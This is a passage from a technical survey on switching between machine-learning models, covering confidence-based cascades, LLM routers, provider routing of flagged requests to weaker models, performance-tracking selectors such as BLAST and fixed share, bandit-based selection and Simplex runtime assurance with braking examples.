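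If nothing in the first model's output indicates where the second model fails, the extra network can only predict the second model's average performance, and the rule becomes a confidence threshold again. The extra network can also overfit. In a version of the dog experiment in which the second model had trained on 8% of the other pictures, one learned rule did well on its training data but poorly on new images, even though the extra network had hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they leave for later work the inputs that would most worry a safety designer, those from outside the training distribution.

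### Traffic signs with the option to refuse

*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) describes a cascade of three networks that classify German traffic signs into 43 types. In front of each one is a *meta-classifier*, another network that estimates from the image the probability that the classifier behind it will be right. If the estimate is above 0.9, that classifier labels the image. Otherwise, the image moves on to the next meta-classifier. The second and third classifiers were trained on images that the earlier meta-classifiers had rejected, so they specialize in difficult cases. If all three meta-classifiers reject an image, the system gives no answer and can trigger a safety measure, such as slowing the car.

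The results on 12,630 test images were:

| System | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Cascade with refusal | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Cascade in which the third model must answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

Nearly all of the fall in errors came from refusing. The cascade with refusal classified only 202 more images correctly than the first model alone, but it refused 3,533. Most refusals were justified, since the third model would have misclassified 88% of the refused images. Refusing is therefore better than forcing an answer unless a refusal is more than 88% as bad as an error. However, the first model alone would have classified 937 of the refused images correctly.

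In the first stage, the meta-classifier made two kinds of mistake. The first model was wrong on 4,738 images, and the meta-classifier accepted 700 of those answers, a missed-switch rate of 14.8%. The model was right on 7,892 images, and the meta-classifier rejected 1,234 of those answers, or 15.6%. Because the first model was wrong so often, most of the rejected answers were wrong. If the first model were right on 98% of images and the meta-classifier kept the same two error rates, about 90% of the answers it rejected would be correct.

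It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from having several models. The three classifiers have layers of only 32, 16 and 8 units. The meta-classifiers that select among them are more complex, each with an image-processing layer and five further layers of up to 256 units. Aldomà and colleagues compare the cascade only with the first small network. One larger network that refuses when its own top-class probability is low might do as well.

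### Choosing between language models

Language models vary widely in price, so sending easy questions to a cheap model can save a lot of money. A *router* chooses a model before any has answered, whereas a cascade gets an answer from the cheap model first. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a rule that falls between the two. Before the cheap model writes anything, a small classifier called a probe reads its internal activity and estimates its chance of answering correctly. If the estimate is below a threshold, the question goes to a stronger model. With a threshold of 0.6, the system matched the 91.2% accuracy of one of the models at 17% lower cost. The rule doesn't estimate how well the stronger model would do, so it relies on the same hidden assumption about *e*.

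Developers have reported much larger savings. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that the developers of FrugalGPT, an early language-model cascade, claimed to match the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. It also warns that some published savings omit some of the costs. For example, the figures for a router called BEST-Route do not appear to include the cost of the model that scores the candidate answers.

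In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routing methods under common conditions. To compare cost and accuracy, they used 13 flagship models from 2025 and ten question sets in fields such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. GPT-5 was the best single model. The best routing methods raised average accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others never reached GPT-5's accuracy, and FrugalGPT did poorly at saving money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chose from a different set of models, so its score reflects both the router and the models available to it.

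In a separate test with 20 small models, the leading methods did about as well as a simple rule that sends each set of questions to the model that is best at it on average. Their choices may therefore depend more on a question's subject than on its difficulty for a particular model. They did badly on questions that few models answered correctly. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, two of the leading methods picked a correct model less than 25% of the time, compared with at most 15% for picking at random. These questions account for much of the gap between the routers and an oracle selector.

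A newer method narrows the gap a little. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) trains a cascade by reinforcement learning, which rewards good sequences of decisions, and uses no separate model to estimate the quality of each answer. It reached 68.81% with 13 models, 3.69 percentage points above GPT-5 and 0.97 above the best router in the comparison. It also cost more than either at that setting. Most of the improvement came from a few kinds of task.

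### Routing in ChatGPT

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI was testing a router for sensitive and emotional conversations (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router can move a single message to a model that OpenAI considers better at handling such topics. Turley compared this with the existing practice of sending questions that need more thought to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.1 describes an Auto setting that routes each query to the most suitable model (also quoted in Willison, 2025).

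OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT Enterprise describes a workspace setting that makes the automatic router send reasoning requests to a smaller reasoning model instead of the full one. The threshold for "needs more thought" can therefore stay the same while the model that handles those requests changes, which also changes *e* and *k*. With the newer GPT-6, users can choose how much the model thinks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

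### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

OpenAI and Anthropic also switch models to prevent misuse. Here the score estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the fallback is deliberately less capable. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes this arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026. Automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate work, but did not say how often.

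Needless switches are hard to avoid because the purpose of a request is often unclear from its text. In describing its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it. Both requests get the same score, just as the day and night images did. The programme adds a second signal by letting users verify their identity, so they can keep using the more capable model for legitimate work.

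Anthropic built a broader version into Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. According to the launch announcement, separate classifiers checked for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, and the user received a notice. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified fallbacks, so the share of sessions with a needless one must be lower. It is also an average over all users, and a biologist would have met far more fallbacks than a typical programmer.

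Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the deliberate overreach a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to catch some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The cost formula shows why this can be reasonable. Let *p* now be the probability that a request is harmless, and suppose that helping with a harmful one is 10,000 times as bad as a needless fallback. If the weaker model could give no harmful help, *e* would be zero and the threshold would be 0.9999. A request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful (*p* = 0.999) should then go to the weaker model. These numbers are only an illustration, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the same kind of reason. It says that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that many were legitimate, because misuse could be catastrophic.

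By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch and had retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the latest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because the company now lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. Both figures combine the effects of more accurate classifiers and a narrower definition of what to block. Both are also relative changes, so nobody outside the company can work out how many fallbacks are still needless without knowing how many were needless to begin with.

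Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that one primary model can have different fallbacks for different kinds of risk. Opus 5.5 hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but no model answers attempts to extract Opus 5.5's internal reasoning. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user did not write can trigger a fallback. The conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Anthropic states that, as of September 2026, its false-positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, but it does not give the rates.

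OpenAI later adopted a different procedure for GPT-5.6. According to its help page on safety checks, a suspicious request gets an additional automated check, which can delay the answer. The user may be able to retry with a faster, weaker model, but the system does not switch models silently. This adds a step between the score and the switch, so a false alarm can delay the answer instead of making it worse.

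Software developers who use these models through an API may have to supply the fallback themselves. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity in the API can lead to an error message or a temporary loss of access. In its billing guide for Fable 5, Anthropic tells API customers to configure the switch to Opus 4.8. If they don't, a false alarm leaves their program without an answer.

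## Rules that follow recent performance

A performance rule compares the models' recent errors once the correct answers are known, so engineers don't have to trust any model's own confidence. This differs from using confidence and anomaly scores, which estimate whether an answer is right before the correct one is known. Performance rules suit tasks such as forecasting, where the correct answers arrive soon.

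### Scoring the latest outcomes

The basic algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Every model makes a prediction.
2. The selector passes on the prediction of the model with the lowest average error over the last *n* outcomes.
3. When the true outcome arrives, the selector records the error of every model, including those it did not use.
4. It deletes the oldest error in each record and calculates the averages again.

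Van Rijn, Holmes and colleagues (2017) call their version BLAST, short for "best last", in *The online performance estimation framework*. They designed it for data streams, in which examples arrive one after another and the relation between inputs and correct answers can change over time (*concept drift*). In a stream of electricity data, the most accurate of four classifiers often changed from one block of 1,000 examples to the next. BLAST's models keep learning from the stream, but the selector always scores a model on an example before the model learns from it, so that a model can't get a good score by memorising.

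A sliding window has a sharp edge. An error counts fully until it is *n* outcomes old and then stops counting, so the ranking can change merely because an old error has left the window. Van Rijn and colleagues therefore prefer a *fading* score, which they update after each outcome:

*P*(new) = *d* · *P*(old) + (1 − *d*) · *c*

Here *c* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *d*, the fading factor, is slightly below 1. With *d* = 0.999, an outcome loses half its influence after about 690 more outcomes, and with *d* = 0.99, after about 69. The selector stores one number per model instead of *n*. In their experiments, the fading factor was also easier to tune than the window size.

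### How long the window should be

Suppose model A errs on 2% of inputs and model B on 4%, with independent errors, and a selector uses whichever model made fewer errors in the last 100 outcomes. A makes two errors on average in that window and B makes four, but chance can easily reverse the order. The difference between the two counts has a mean of 2 and a variance of 100 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) = 5.8, so its standard deviation is about 2.4. With a normal approximation, and with ties decided by a coin toss, the selector picks the worse model about 20% of the time. Its average error rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%, which is higher than the 2% from always using A.

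A longer window makes this mistake rarer but delays the response to a change. Suppose A's error rate suddenly rises to 10% while B's stays at 4%. The window still contains A's good results from before the change, so on average A's score becomes worse than B's only once newer results fill a quarter of the window.

| Window | Chance of picking the worse model before the change | Average error rate before the change | Outcomes until B overtakes A after the change |
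|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 2.4% | 25 |
| 400 | 5% | 2.1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.01% | 250 |

During the delay, the system makes about six more errors per 100 outcomes than it would with B. That adds up to 1.5 extra errors for the shortest window and 15 for the longest. The best window depends on how often such changes happen, which designers seldom know beforehand.

A selector needs much more data to distinguish models with similar error rates. If the rates are 2% and 2.5%, it needs about 1,200 outcomes to reduce its chance of choosing the worse model to one in five, though a wrong choice raises the error rate by only half a percentage point. The selector may switch back and forth between such models by chance. Designers can reduce this switching with hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for switching back than for switching away.

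The comparison can become easier or harder when errors are not independent. It becomes easier if A and B often fail on the same inputs, because shared errors add equally to both counts. If both models fail together on 1% of inputs, the chance of a wrong choice in a window of 100 falls to about 16%. The comparison becomes harder if errors come in runs, because a hundred camera frames from one foggy minute give much less information about a detector than a hundred frames from different days.

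These rules can barely detect rare failures. If one model fails once in 100,000 outcomes and another once in 10,000, about 90% of windows of 1,000 outcomes contain no failure by either, so the two models score the same. A window of 1,000 outcomes without a failure sets only a loose upper limit on a model's failure rate. Even a window of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failure by the first model. When a failure does appear, the selector avoids the model that failed until the failure has left the window, even if that model is the safer of the two.

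### Using similar inputs and predicted errors

Dynamic classifier selection uses the classifier that did best on the labelled examples most similar to the new input, rather than the one with the lowest average recent error. The examples can come from before deployment, so the method doesn't need a steady supply of new outcomes. Choosing how many examples to use involves a trade-off like the one in choosing a window length. With few examples, the measured accuracies are noisy, and with many, the examples are less similar to the input. The method also depends on a measure of similarity that reflects what makes the task hard. TaxiNet, the runway system, failed when shadows crossed the image, but a similarity measure might treat images from two sunny afternoons as similar even if the shadow was in a different place.

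The simple rule that performed about as well as the leading routers in the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues applies the same idea more coarsely, using whole sets of questions instead of similar examples.

Another approach is to predict the models' errors. In *Arbitrage of forecasting experts*, Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2018) pair each forecasting model with an *arbiter*, a second model trained to estimate the size of the forecaster's next error from the current input. If a forecaster of electricity demand does badly on Sunday mornings, its arbiter can learn this and predict a large error next Sunday, whereas a sliding window would reflect the errors only after they happened.

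The arbiters must learn from errors on data the forecasters have not trained on, since errors on training data are misleadingly small. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore split the training series into ten consecutive blocks. They train the forecasters on the first block and test them on the second, then train on the first two and test on the third, and so on. In operation, their method leaves out the half of the forecasters with the largest errors over the last 50 observations and averages the forecasts of the rest. It gives more weight to forecasters with a low predicted error and less to those that largely repeat another forecaster.

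They compared this method with BLAST and other rules on 62 real time series, using 50 forecasting models. Their method had lower error than BLAST on 59 of the series, and on 42 of them the probability that it was really better exceeded 95%. BLAST's average rank was also worse than that of a simple mean of all 50 forecasts. But the arbiters explain only part of their method's advantage, because it also averages forecasts. A version that used only the forecaster with the lowest predicted error did worse than the averaging version on 50 of the 62 series. For numerical forecasts, picking a single model loses a good deal of accuracy, whatever rule is used to pick it.

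### A selector that prefers the simple model

Some users accept that loss because they want to know where each forecast came from. *AALF* ("Almost Always Linear Forecasting"; Jakobs and Liebig, 2024) selects at each step between a linear model, which a person can inspect, and the median forecast of ten small neural networks, which is usually more accurate. The designer sets a target *p*, the share of forecasts that should come from the linear model.

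To train the selector, Jakobs and Liebig first work out the ideal choices on held-out data. They calculate both models' squared errors at every step and sort the steps by the difference. They assign the linear model every step where its error was lower and, if more are needed to reach *p*, the steps where its error was higher by the smallest amount. Nine random forests (groups of decision trees) then learn to reproduce these choices from the last ten values of the series, the difference between the two current forecasts, and an estimate of the difference between their errors.

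The test used 6,318 series from four collections. The numbers below are average errors (root mean squared error), so lower is better. The "recent errors" row shows DETS, an existing method that Jakobs and Liebig restricted to its top-ranked model.

| Method | Pedestrian counts | Web traffic | Air quality | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model only | 0.414 | 1.655 | 0.293 | 0.904 |
| Neural networks only | 0.289 | 1.433 | 0.290 | 0.901 |
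| Recent errors | 0.287 | 1.395 | 0.288 | 0.891 |
| AALF, *p* = 0.5 | 0.287 | 1.433 | 0.288 | 0.877 |
| AALF, *p* = 0.9 | 0.335 | 1.455 | 0.289 | 0.889 |

With a target of 90% linear forecasts, AALF did slightly better than the neural networks on air quality and weather. On pedestrian counts its error was 16% higher than theirs, so using linear forecasts almost always does not suit every kind of data. The simple rule based on recent errors matched AALF at *p* = 0.5 to three decimal places on two collections, beat it on web traffic and did worse on weather. In rankings across all the individual series, AALF was significantly better than every competing selector for values of *p* up to 0.8.

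The actual share of linear forecasts was close to the target *p* on average but varied widely between web-traffic series. Jakobs and Liebig suspect that the ideal choices in those series changed between the selector's training data and the test data. AALF makes the forecasts easier to understand but does not save computation, because it runs both models at every step.

### Choosing again only after a change

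A selector that ranks the models at every step does much of this work for nothing if their relative performance is stable. Saadallah, Priebe and Morik, in *A Drift-based Dynamic Ensemble Members Selection using Clustering for Time Series Forecasting*, keep the current choice until a drift detector raises an alarm. The detector measures how closely each model's recent forecasts correlate with the observed values and watches how far these measurements have moved since the last selection. It raises an alarm when the movement exceeds the *Hoeffding bound*, a limit on how far an average of *W* independent measurements is likely to stray by chance:

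ε = √(*R*² · ln(1/δ) / (2*W*))

*R* is the range of possible values, and 1 − δ is the confidence that a movement within the bound is only chance. With *R* = 1, *W* = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.12. After an alarm, the method takes the better half of its 30 models, groups them by how similar their forecasts are, and averages the forecasts of one model from each group.

On 16 time series, the drift-based method had an average rank of 2.3 among 18 methods and variants, compared with 3.1 for the arbiter method of Cerqueira and colleagues. Each beat the other on seven series. The drift-based method took 66 seconds on average and the arbiter method took 157. This difference doesn't show how much time the drift detector saves, because the arbiter method also has to train a second model for every forecaster. A fair test would compare the same method with and without the detector, but the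 paper doesn't include that comparison.

The detector has two further weaknesses. First, Saadallah and colleagues list δ = 0.95 among their settings. Taken literally, this makes the limit almost eight times tighter than δ = 0.05 and causes many more alarms, so they may have meant a confidence of 95%. Second, the detector uses correlation, which ignores constant errors. If a model's forecasts suddenly become ten degrees too high but still rise and fall with the temperature, the correlation is perfect once the window contains only new forecasts. The alarm ignores the size of recent errors, although the averaging step takes it into account.

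### When the current leader is always wrong

*Follow the leader* is the performance rule with an unlimited window: always use the model with the smallest total loss so far. It can fail badly even when both models are mediocre and nothing about them changes. In this example the first round breaks the tie, and after that the models take turns at being wrong:

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Model in use | Loss of the system |
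|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |

After 100 rounds, A has lost 50 and B 49.5, but the system has lost 99. Once the models take turns being right, a sliding window with an odd number of outcomes gives the same result, because the model that was right last is always ahead by one. A system that scores a daytime model and a night-time model every twelve hours and uses the latest winner could fail in a similar way, by using the daytime model all night.

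In theory, any selector that uses one of two models at a time and chooses it by a fixed rule can be wrong in every round. This happens if, in each round, the model it chooses is wrong and the other is right. At least one of the two models is then wrong in no more than half of the rounds. A selector can avoid this by averaging the models' outputs or by choosing at random, with probabilities that change gradually.

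*Fixed share* does this. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, give each of *k* models a weight *w*ᵢ and update the weights in two steps after each outcome. The first step reduces a model's weight according to its loss ℓᵢ:

*v*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · exp(−ηℓᵢ)

The learning rate η sets how strongly a loss counts. In the second step, each model gives up a small fraction α of its weight, which the other models share equally:

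*w*ᵢ(new) = (1 − α)*v*ᵢ + α/(*k* − 1) · (sum of all the other *v*ⱼ)

Suppose an error halves a model's weight and α is 0.01. Model A is right and model B is wrong 20 times in a row, and then B is right and A is wrong. Without the second step, B's weight has fallen to about a millionth of A's by the time they swap, and B needs 21 outcomes to overtake A. The weight shared in the second step limits how far past errors can lower a model's weight. It keeps B from falling below about 2% of the total, so B overtakes A after six outcomes.

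In the alternating example, a selector that picks a model at random according to these weights loses about 58 of 100 rounds on average, compared with 99 for follow the leader. If each error reduces a weight by 10% instead of half, the average loss falls to about 51 rounds, but the selector reacts more slowly to a real change.

Herbster and Warmuth also prove a *regret bound*, a limit on how much worse the method can do than an ideal competitor. The competitor here knows the whole sequence in advance, divides it into *s* + 1 segments and uses the best single model in each. Over *T* rounds, the extra loss of fixed share is at most proportional to

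*s* · log *k* + *s* · log(*T*/*s*)

With ten models and three switches, this expression is about 24 for 1,000 rounds and 31 for 10,000. Fixed share's loss per round therefore approaches the competitor's, even though the method isn't told when to switch. If no model can lose more than 1 per round, a variant of fixed share has a bound in which the competitor's total loss replaces *T*, so the bound no longer depends on the length of the sequence itself.

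The guarantee covers only the total loss, so it allows a run of errors just after each change, and it gives no protection when all the models are wrong together. It also requires the system to combine the models' outputs in a suitable way and to use a loss function for which combining helps. If the system has to use one model's output and picks it at random, the guarantees are weaker, and the extra loss can grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

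The designer also has to choose α, which should match how often the best model changes. *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* (Bousquet) proposes a method for tuning α automatically. Its additional loss is at most that of estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, but its memory use grows with the number of models times the number of rounds.

In practice, fixed share did poorly on the forecasting series. The arbiter method of Cerqueira and colleagues beat it on 56 of 62 series and tied it on the other six, and the drift-based method beat it on 15 of 16. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound compares fixed share only with sequences of single models, and an average of several good forecasts can be better than any one of them.

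### Outcomes that arrive late or never

All these rules assume that the true outcomes arrive soon enough to be useful. Any delay adds to the reaction time. In the earlier example, where A's error rate rose to 10%, a selector with a window of 100 reacted after 25 outcomes. If each outcome arrives 500 predictions late, the selector reacts after 525 predictions and makes about 32 extra errors instead of 1.5. Shortening the window can't make up for this, since even a window of one would be 500 predictions out of date.

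Missing outcomes can also distort the comparison. A bank finds out whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants the loan. When the model in use rejects an applicant whom the other model would have accepted, nobody learns which model was right. Outcomes are also missing when people check only the images on which two detectors disagree. The errors that both detectors make are never recorded, so both look more accurate than they are. The two can still be compared, but an absolute limit such as "use the fallback if both models err on more than 5% of inputs" does not work.

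If the true outcome never becomes known, the selector needs a substitute to judge the models by. A drone descending from 40 metres to ten could compare what it detected at 40 metres with the clearer view at ten. At 5 m/s that takes six seconds, and most of the descent is over by the time the result is available. The result could still help to choose a detector for the next landing. The comparison won't reveal a person whom both detectors miss at both heights.

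### Scoring models that are not in use

The basic algorithm runs every model on every input so that it can score them all. If it scores only the model in use, the selector can get stuck on a worse model. Suppose A's true error rate is 2% and B's is 4%, but A happens to make three errors in its first 50 outcomes. The selector switches to B, whose average settles near 4%. A's average stays at 6% because the selector no longer collects results for it, so the selector may never switch back.

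Choosing between options when only the chosen one gives any information is called the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines. A good strategy has to try the apparently worse options now and then. *Thompson sampling* counts each model's successes and failures and uses the counts to work out which success rates are plausible. It draws one plausible rate at random for each model and tries the model with the highest draw. A model with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again.

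Trying a model that is probably worse is acceptable when choosing a web advertisement, but not when controlling an aircraft. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) separates the trials from the decisions. One model makes all the decisions during a period, while Thompson sampling picks one candidate to test in the background on each new case. The period ends when there is a 95% probability that continuing would improve the choice by no more than 1%. The model with the highest share of successful tests makes the decisions in the next period.

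One example is a system that estimates bail for people awaiting trial, using more than four million records from Connecticut. The selector judges the models by fairness instead of accuracy. For each case, it creates copies of the person's record with every combination of gender and race and measures how much the predicted bail varies between them. The test counts as a success if the variance is below a limit. The score is available immediately because it doesn't depend on the true outcome. But it measures only consistency, so a model that set the same excessive bail for everyone would get a perfect score.

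Anisetti and colleagues trained five models of the same type on random parts of the data and ran ten experiments. They dropped one model that had never come first in an initial comparison. They then varied the *memory*, the share of the previous period's counts that the selector carries over to the next:

| Memory | Average number of model changes per experiment |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34 |
| 10% | 20 |
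| 25% | 16 |

More memory makes the selector more stable, as a longer window does. Raising the memory setting from 5% to 25% also increased the paper's measure of ranking error by 49%. But that measure treats the ranking without memory as correct, so it would penalise memory even if the memoryless ranking were mostly noise. This is a real possibility, because the models came from the same algorithm and similar data, and the researchers did not make any of them worse during the test. The experiments show how often the method switches, but not whether it would detect a model that had become unfair.

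The method can also switch before a period ends if the model in use falls too far behind the estimated best one. Anisetti and colleagues report that 89% of these early switches were needed and that 93% of the needed ones went to the right replacement, judged by the selector's own ranking at the end of the period. An independent check would require a model that is known to have changed and a record of how long the selector took to replace it.

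### When a good record misleads

A rule that follows recent performance reacts late when conditions change, even if its record is complete and up to date. If a car drives out of sunlight into a tunnel, its recent results all come from sunlight, so the selector starts the tunnel with the model that did best outside. After enough errors in the tunnel, it switches to the model that works better there, and it may then keep that model for a while after the exit. A few bad predictions after each change are often tolerable in forecasting, but in a car they may cause a crash. When designers can foresee a change, a rule that tests the conditions can switch models before the first error.

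The average error can also favour the more dangerous model. Take two person detectors for a landing drone, with invented error rates:

| Detector | False alarms | Missed people | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| B | 3.9% | 0.1% | 4% |

A performance rule that counts all errors equally selects A, which misses five times as many people as B. If a missed person instead counts, for example, 100 times as much as a false alarm, B has the lower expected loss, at 0.14 per input compared with 0.52 for A. But the comparison then depends mainly on rare events. In 55% of windows of 100 outcomes, neither detector misses anyone, so only the false alarms count and the selector usually chooses A. A longer window would include more missed people, but the drone would already have made those errors.

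## Handing over to a safe fallback in time

In a moving vehicle, a selector that waits for the primary model's first error may switch too late for any fallback to prevent an accident. The Simplex architecture instead decides when to switch based on whether the fallback can still keep the system safe. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented the architecture as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process.

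The selector in a Simplex system is called the *decision module*. It monitors the system's state and decides whether to carry out commands from the unverified primary, today often a neural network, or from the verified fallback.

### The recoverable region

The decision module has to hand over while the fallback can still keep the system safe, so checking that nothing has gone wrong yet is not enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it still meets the safety requirement, but no controller can stop it in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the *constraint set*, which contains every state that meets the requirement now, from the *safe set*, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep meeting it forever.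 The fallback's safe set is called the *recoverable region*, *R*.

The fallback cannot take over instantly. Let Δ be the time until the next check plus the time the fallback needs to take effect, and let Reach(*x*, Δ) be the set of all states that the system could get to from state *x* in that time, whatever the primary does. The rule is to keep the primary only if

Reach(*x*, Δ) ⊆ *R*

The fallback must be able to recover from every state the primary could bring about before the fallback takes effect. Some systems check only the command the primary has proposed. This lets the primary stay in control longer, but the module must then receive each command before the system carries it out.

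The region depends on the fallback as well as on the vehicle. A fallback that brakes at half strength has a smaller region than one that brakes fully, so it has to take over earlier. The rule doesn't depend on how the primary works, so the primary can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

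### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, and its fallback brakes in a straight line at a constant rate *b*. Braking takes *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the car travels *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops. If the fallback takes effect after a delay τ, the car also travels *v*τ at full speed. The fallback must therefore take over at a distance of at least

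*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*)

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², needs 4 + 40 = 44 metres to stop. If the road is slippery and allows only 2.5 m/s², it needs 4 + 80 = 84 metres.

A selector that still switches at 44 metres on the slippery road fails even without a software fault. Its distance and speed readings are right, and the fallback brakes as hard as the road allows. But only 40 metres remain after the delay, so the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

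Both distances assume exact measurements and a primary that holds its speed during the delay. The table adds three less favourable assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements, constant speed during the delay | 44.0 m | 84.0 m |
| The primary accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 45.7 m | 87.3 m |
| The true speed may also be 1 m/s above the reading | 50.0 m | 95.8 m |
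| The obstacle may also be 2 m closer than the reading | 52.0 m | 97.8 m |

The speed error matters more than the distance error because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A designer could use 97.8 metres on every road, but on a dry road the fallback would take over from the primary almost 46 metres too early. At 20 m/s, that is 2.3 seconds too early at every such approach.

Using a different limit for each road surface requires identifying the surface. *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes a design for controlling a car's speed and wheel slip. Its fallback stores several models of how the car behaves, such as one for snow and one for ice, because a single model built in advance can't cover all conditions. If none fits, the system learns a new model from the latest sensor data. It learns continuously because the car could otherwise lose control while the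 system was still collecting data. The design assumes that the car's sensors identify the driving conditions accurately. If they misidentify ice as wet asphalt, the fallback may again rely on braking power that the car does not have.

Damage to the vehicle can have the same effect as a slippery road. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds to commands, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. For example, worn brakes that slow the vehicle at only 2.5 m/s² on a dry road would also raise the required distance to 84 metres.

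### Ways to find the boundary

Unlike the car, most systems have no simple formula for the edge of their recoverable region. One approach is to calculate a region before deployment. Engineers look for an energy-like function *V*(*x*) that is zero at the state the fallback aims for and falls whenever the fallback is in control. If all states with *V*(*x*) below some limit *c* also meet the safety requirement, the fallback can recover from any of them, because *V* cannot rise back to *c*. These states form a *region of attraction*. A common choice is *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* lists the state variables and *P* is a table of fixed weights. The region is then an ellipsoid, and checking whether a state lies inside it takes a few multiplications.

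The true region of recoverable states is rarely an ellipsoid, so the calculated ellipsoid leaves out many of these states and causes needless switches. Hobbs and colleagues note that precomputed regions can be far too small and that the calculation becomes impractical for complex systems with many state variables.

A second approach is to simulate the fallback from the current state during operation. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the simulated path must satisfy the safety requirement for its whole length and end in a *backup set*, a small set of states that engineers already know to be permanently safe. Examples are a car stopped at the roadside or an aircraft circling in clear airspace. Because the path ends in the backup set, a simulation of a few seconds can show that the fallback will remain safe indefinitely. If the road becomes slippery, the system only has to change the braking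 figure in the simulation, not recalculate the whole region.

A single simulation starts from one exact state. If the sensors are imprecise or the wind is uncertain, the software has to calculate all the states that might follow, which is called *reachability analysis*. The set of possible states can have a complicated shape, so at each step the software encloses it in a simpler, slightly larger one. The excess can build up until the calculated set touches an obstacle that the real vehicle would miss. The calculation may also take too long for a small on-board computer, and a safety check that misses its deadline is useless unless the system has something else to rely on.

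### Checking the plan instead of the fallback

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, give the system something else to rely on, a stored plan that has already passed the check. Their method also removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. At each step:

1. The primary proposes one command.
2. The fallback writes a plan that starts with this command and continues with a recovery manoeuvre.
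3. The decision module checks the plan by simulation or reachability analysis. It accepts the plan only if the system stays safe at every step and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the module rejects the plan or runs out of time, it keeps the stored one.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, it repeats that command.

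Suppose the car at 20 m/s makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 5 m/s² without delay. At 43 metres from the obstacle, the proposed plan is to drive on for one step and then brake. This needs 2 + 40 = 42 metres, so the module accepts the plan and the car drives on. At 41 metres, the same plan still needs 42 metres, so the module rejects it. The car then follows the stored plan, which now begins with braking, and stops one metre before the obstacle.

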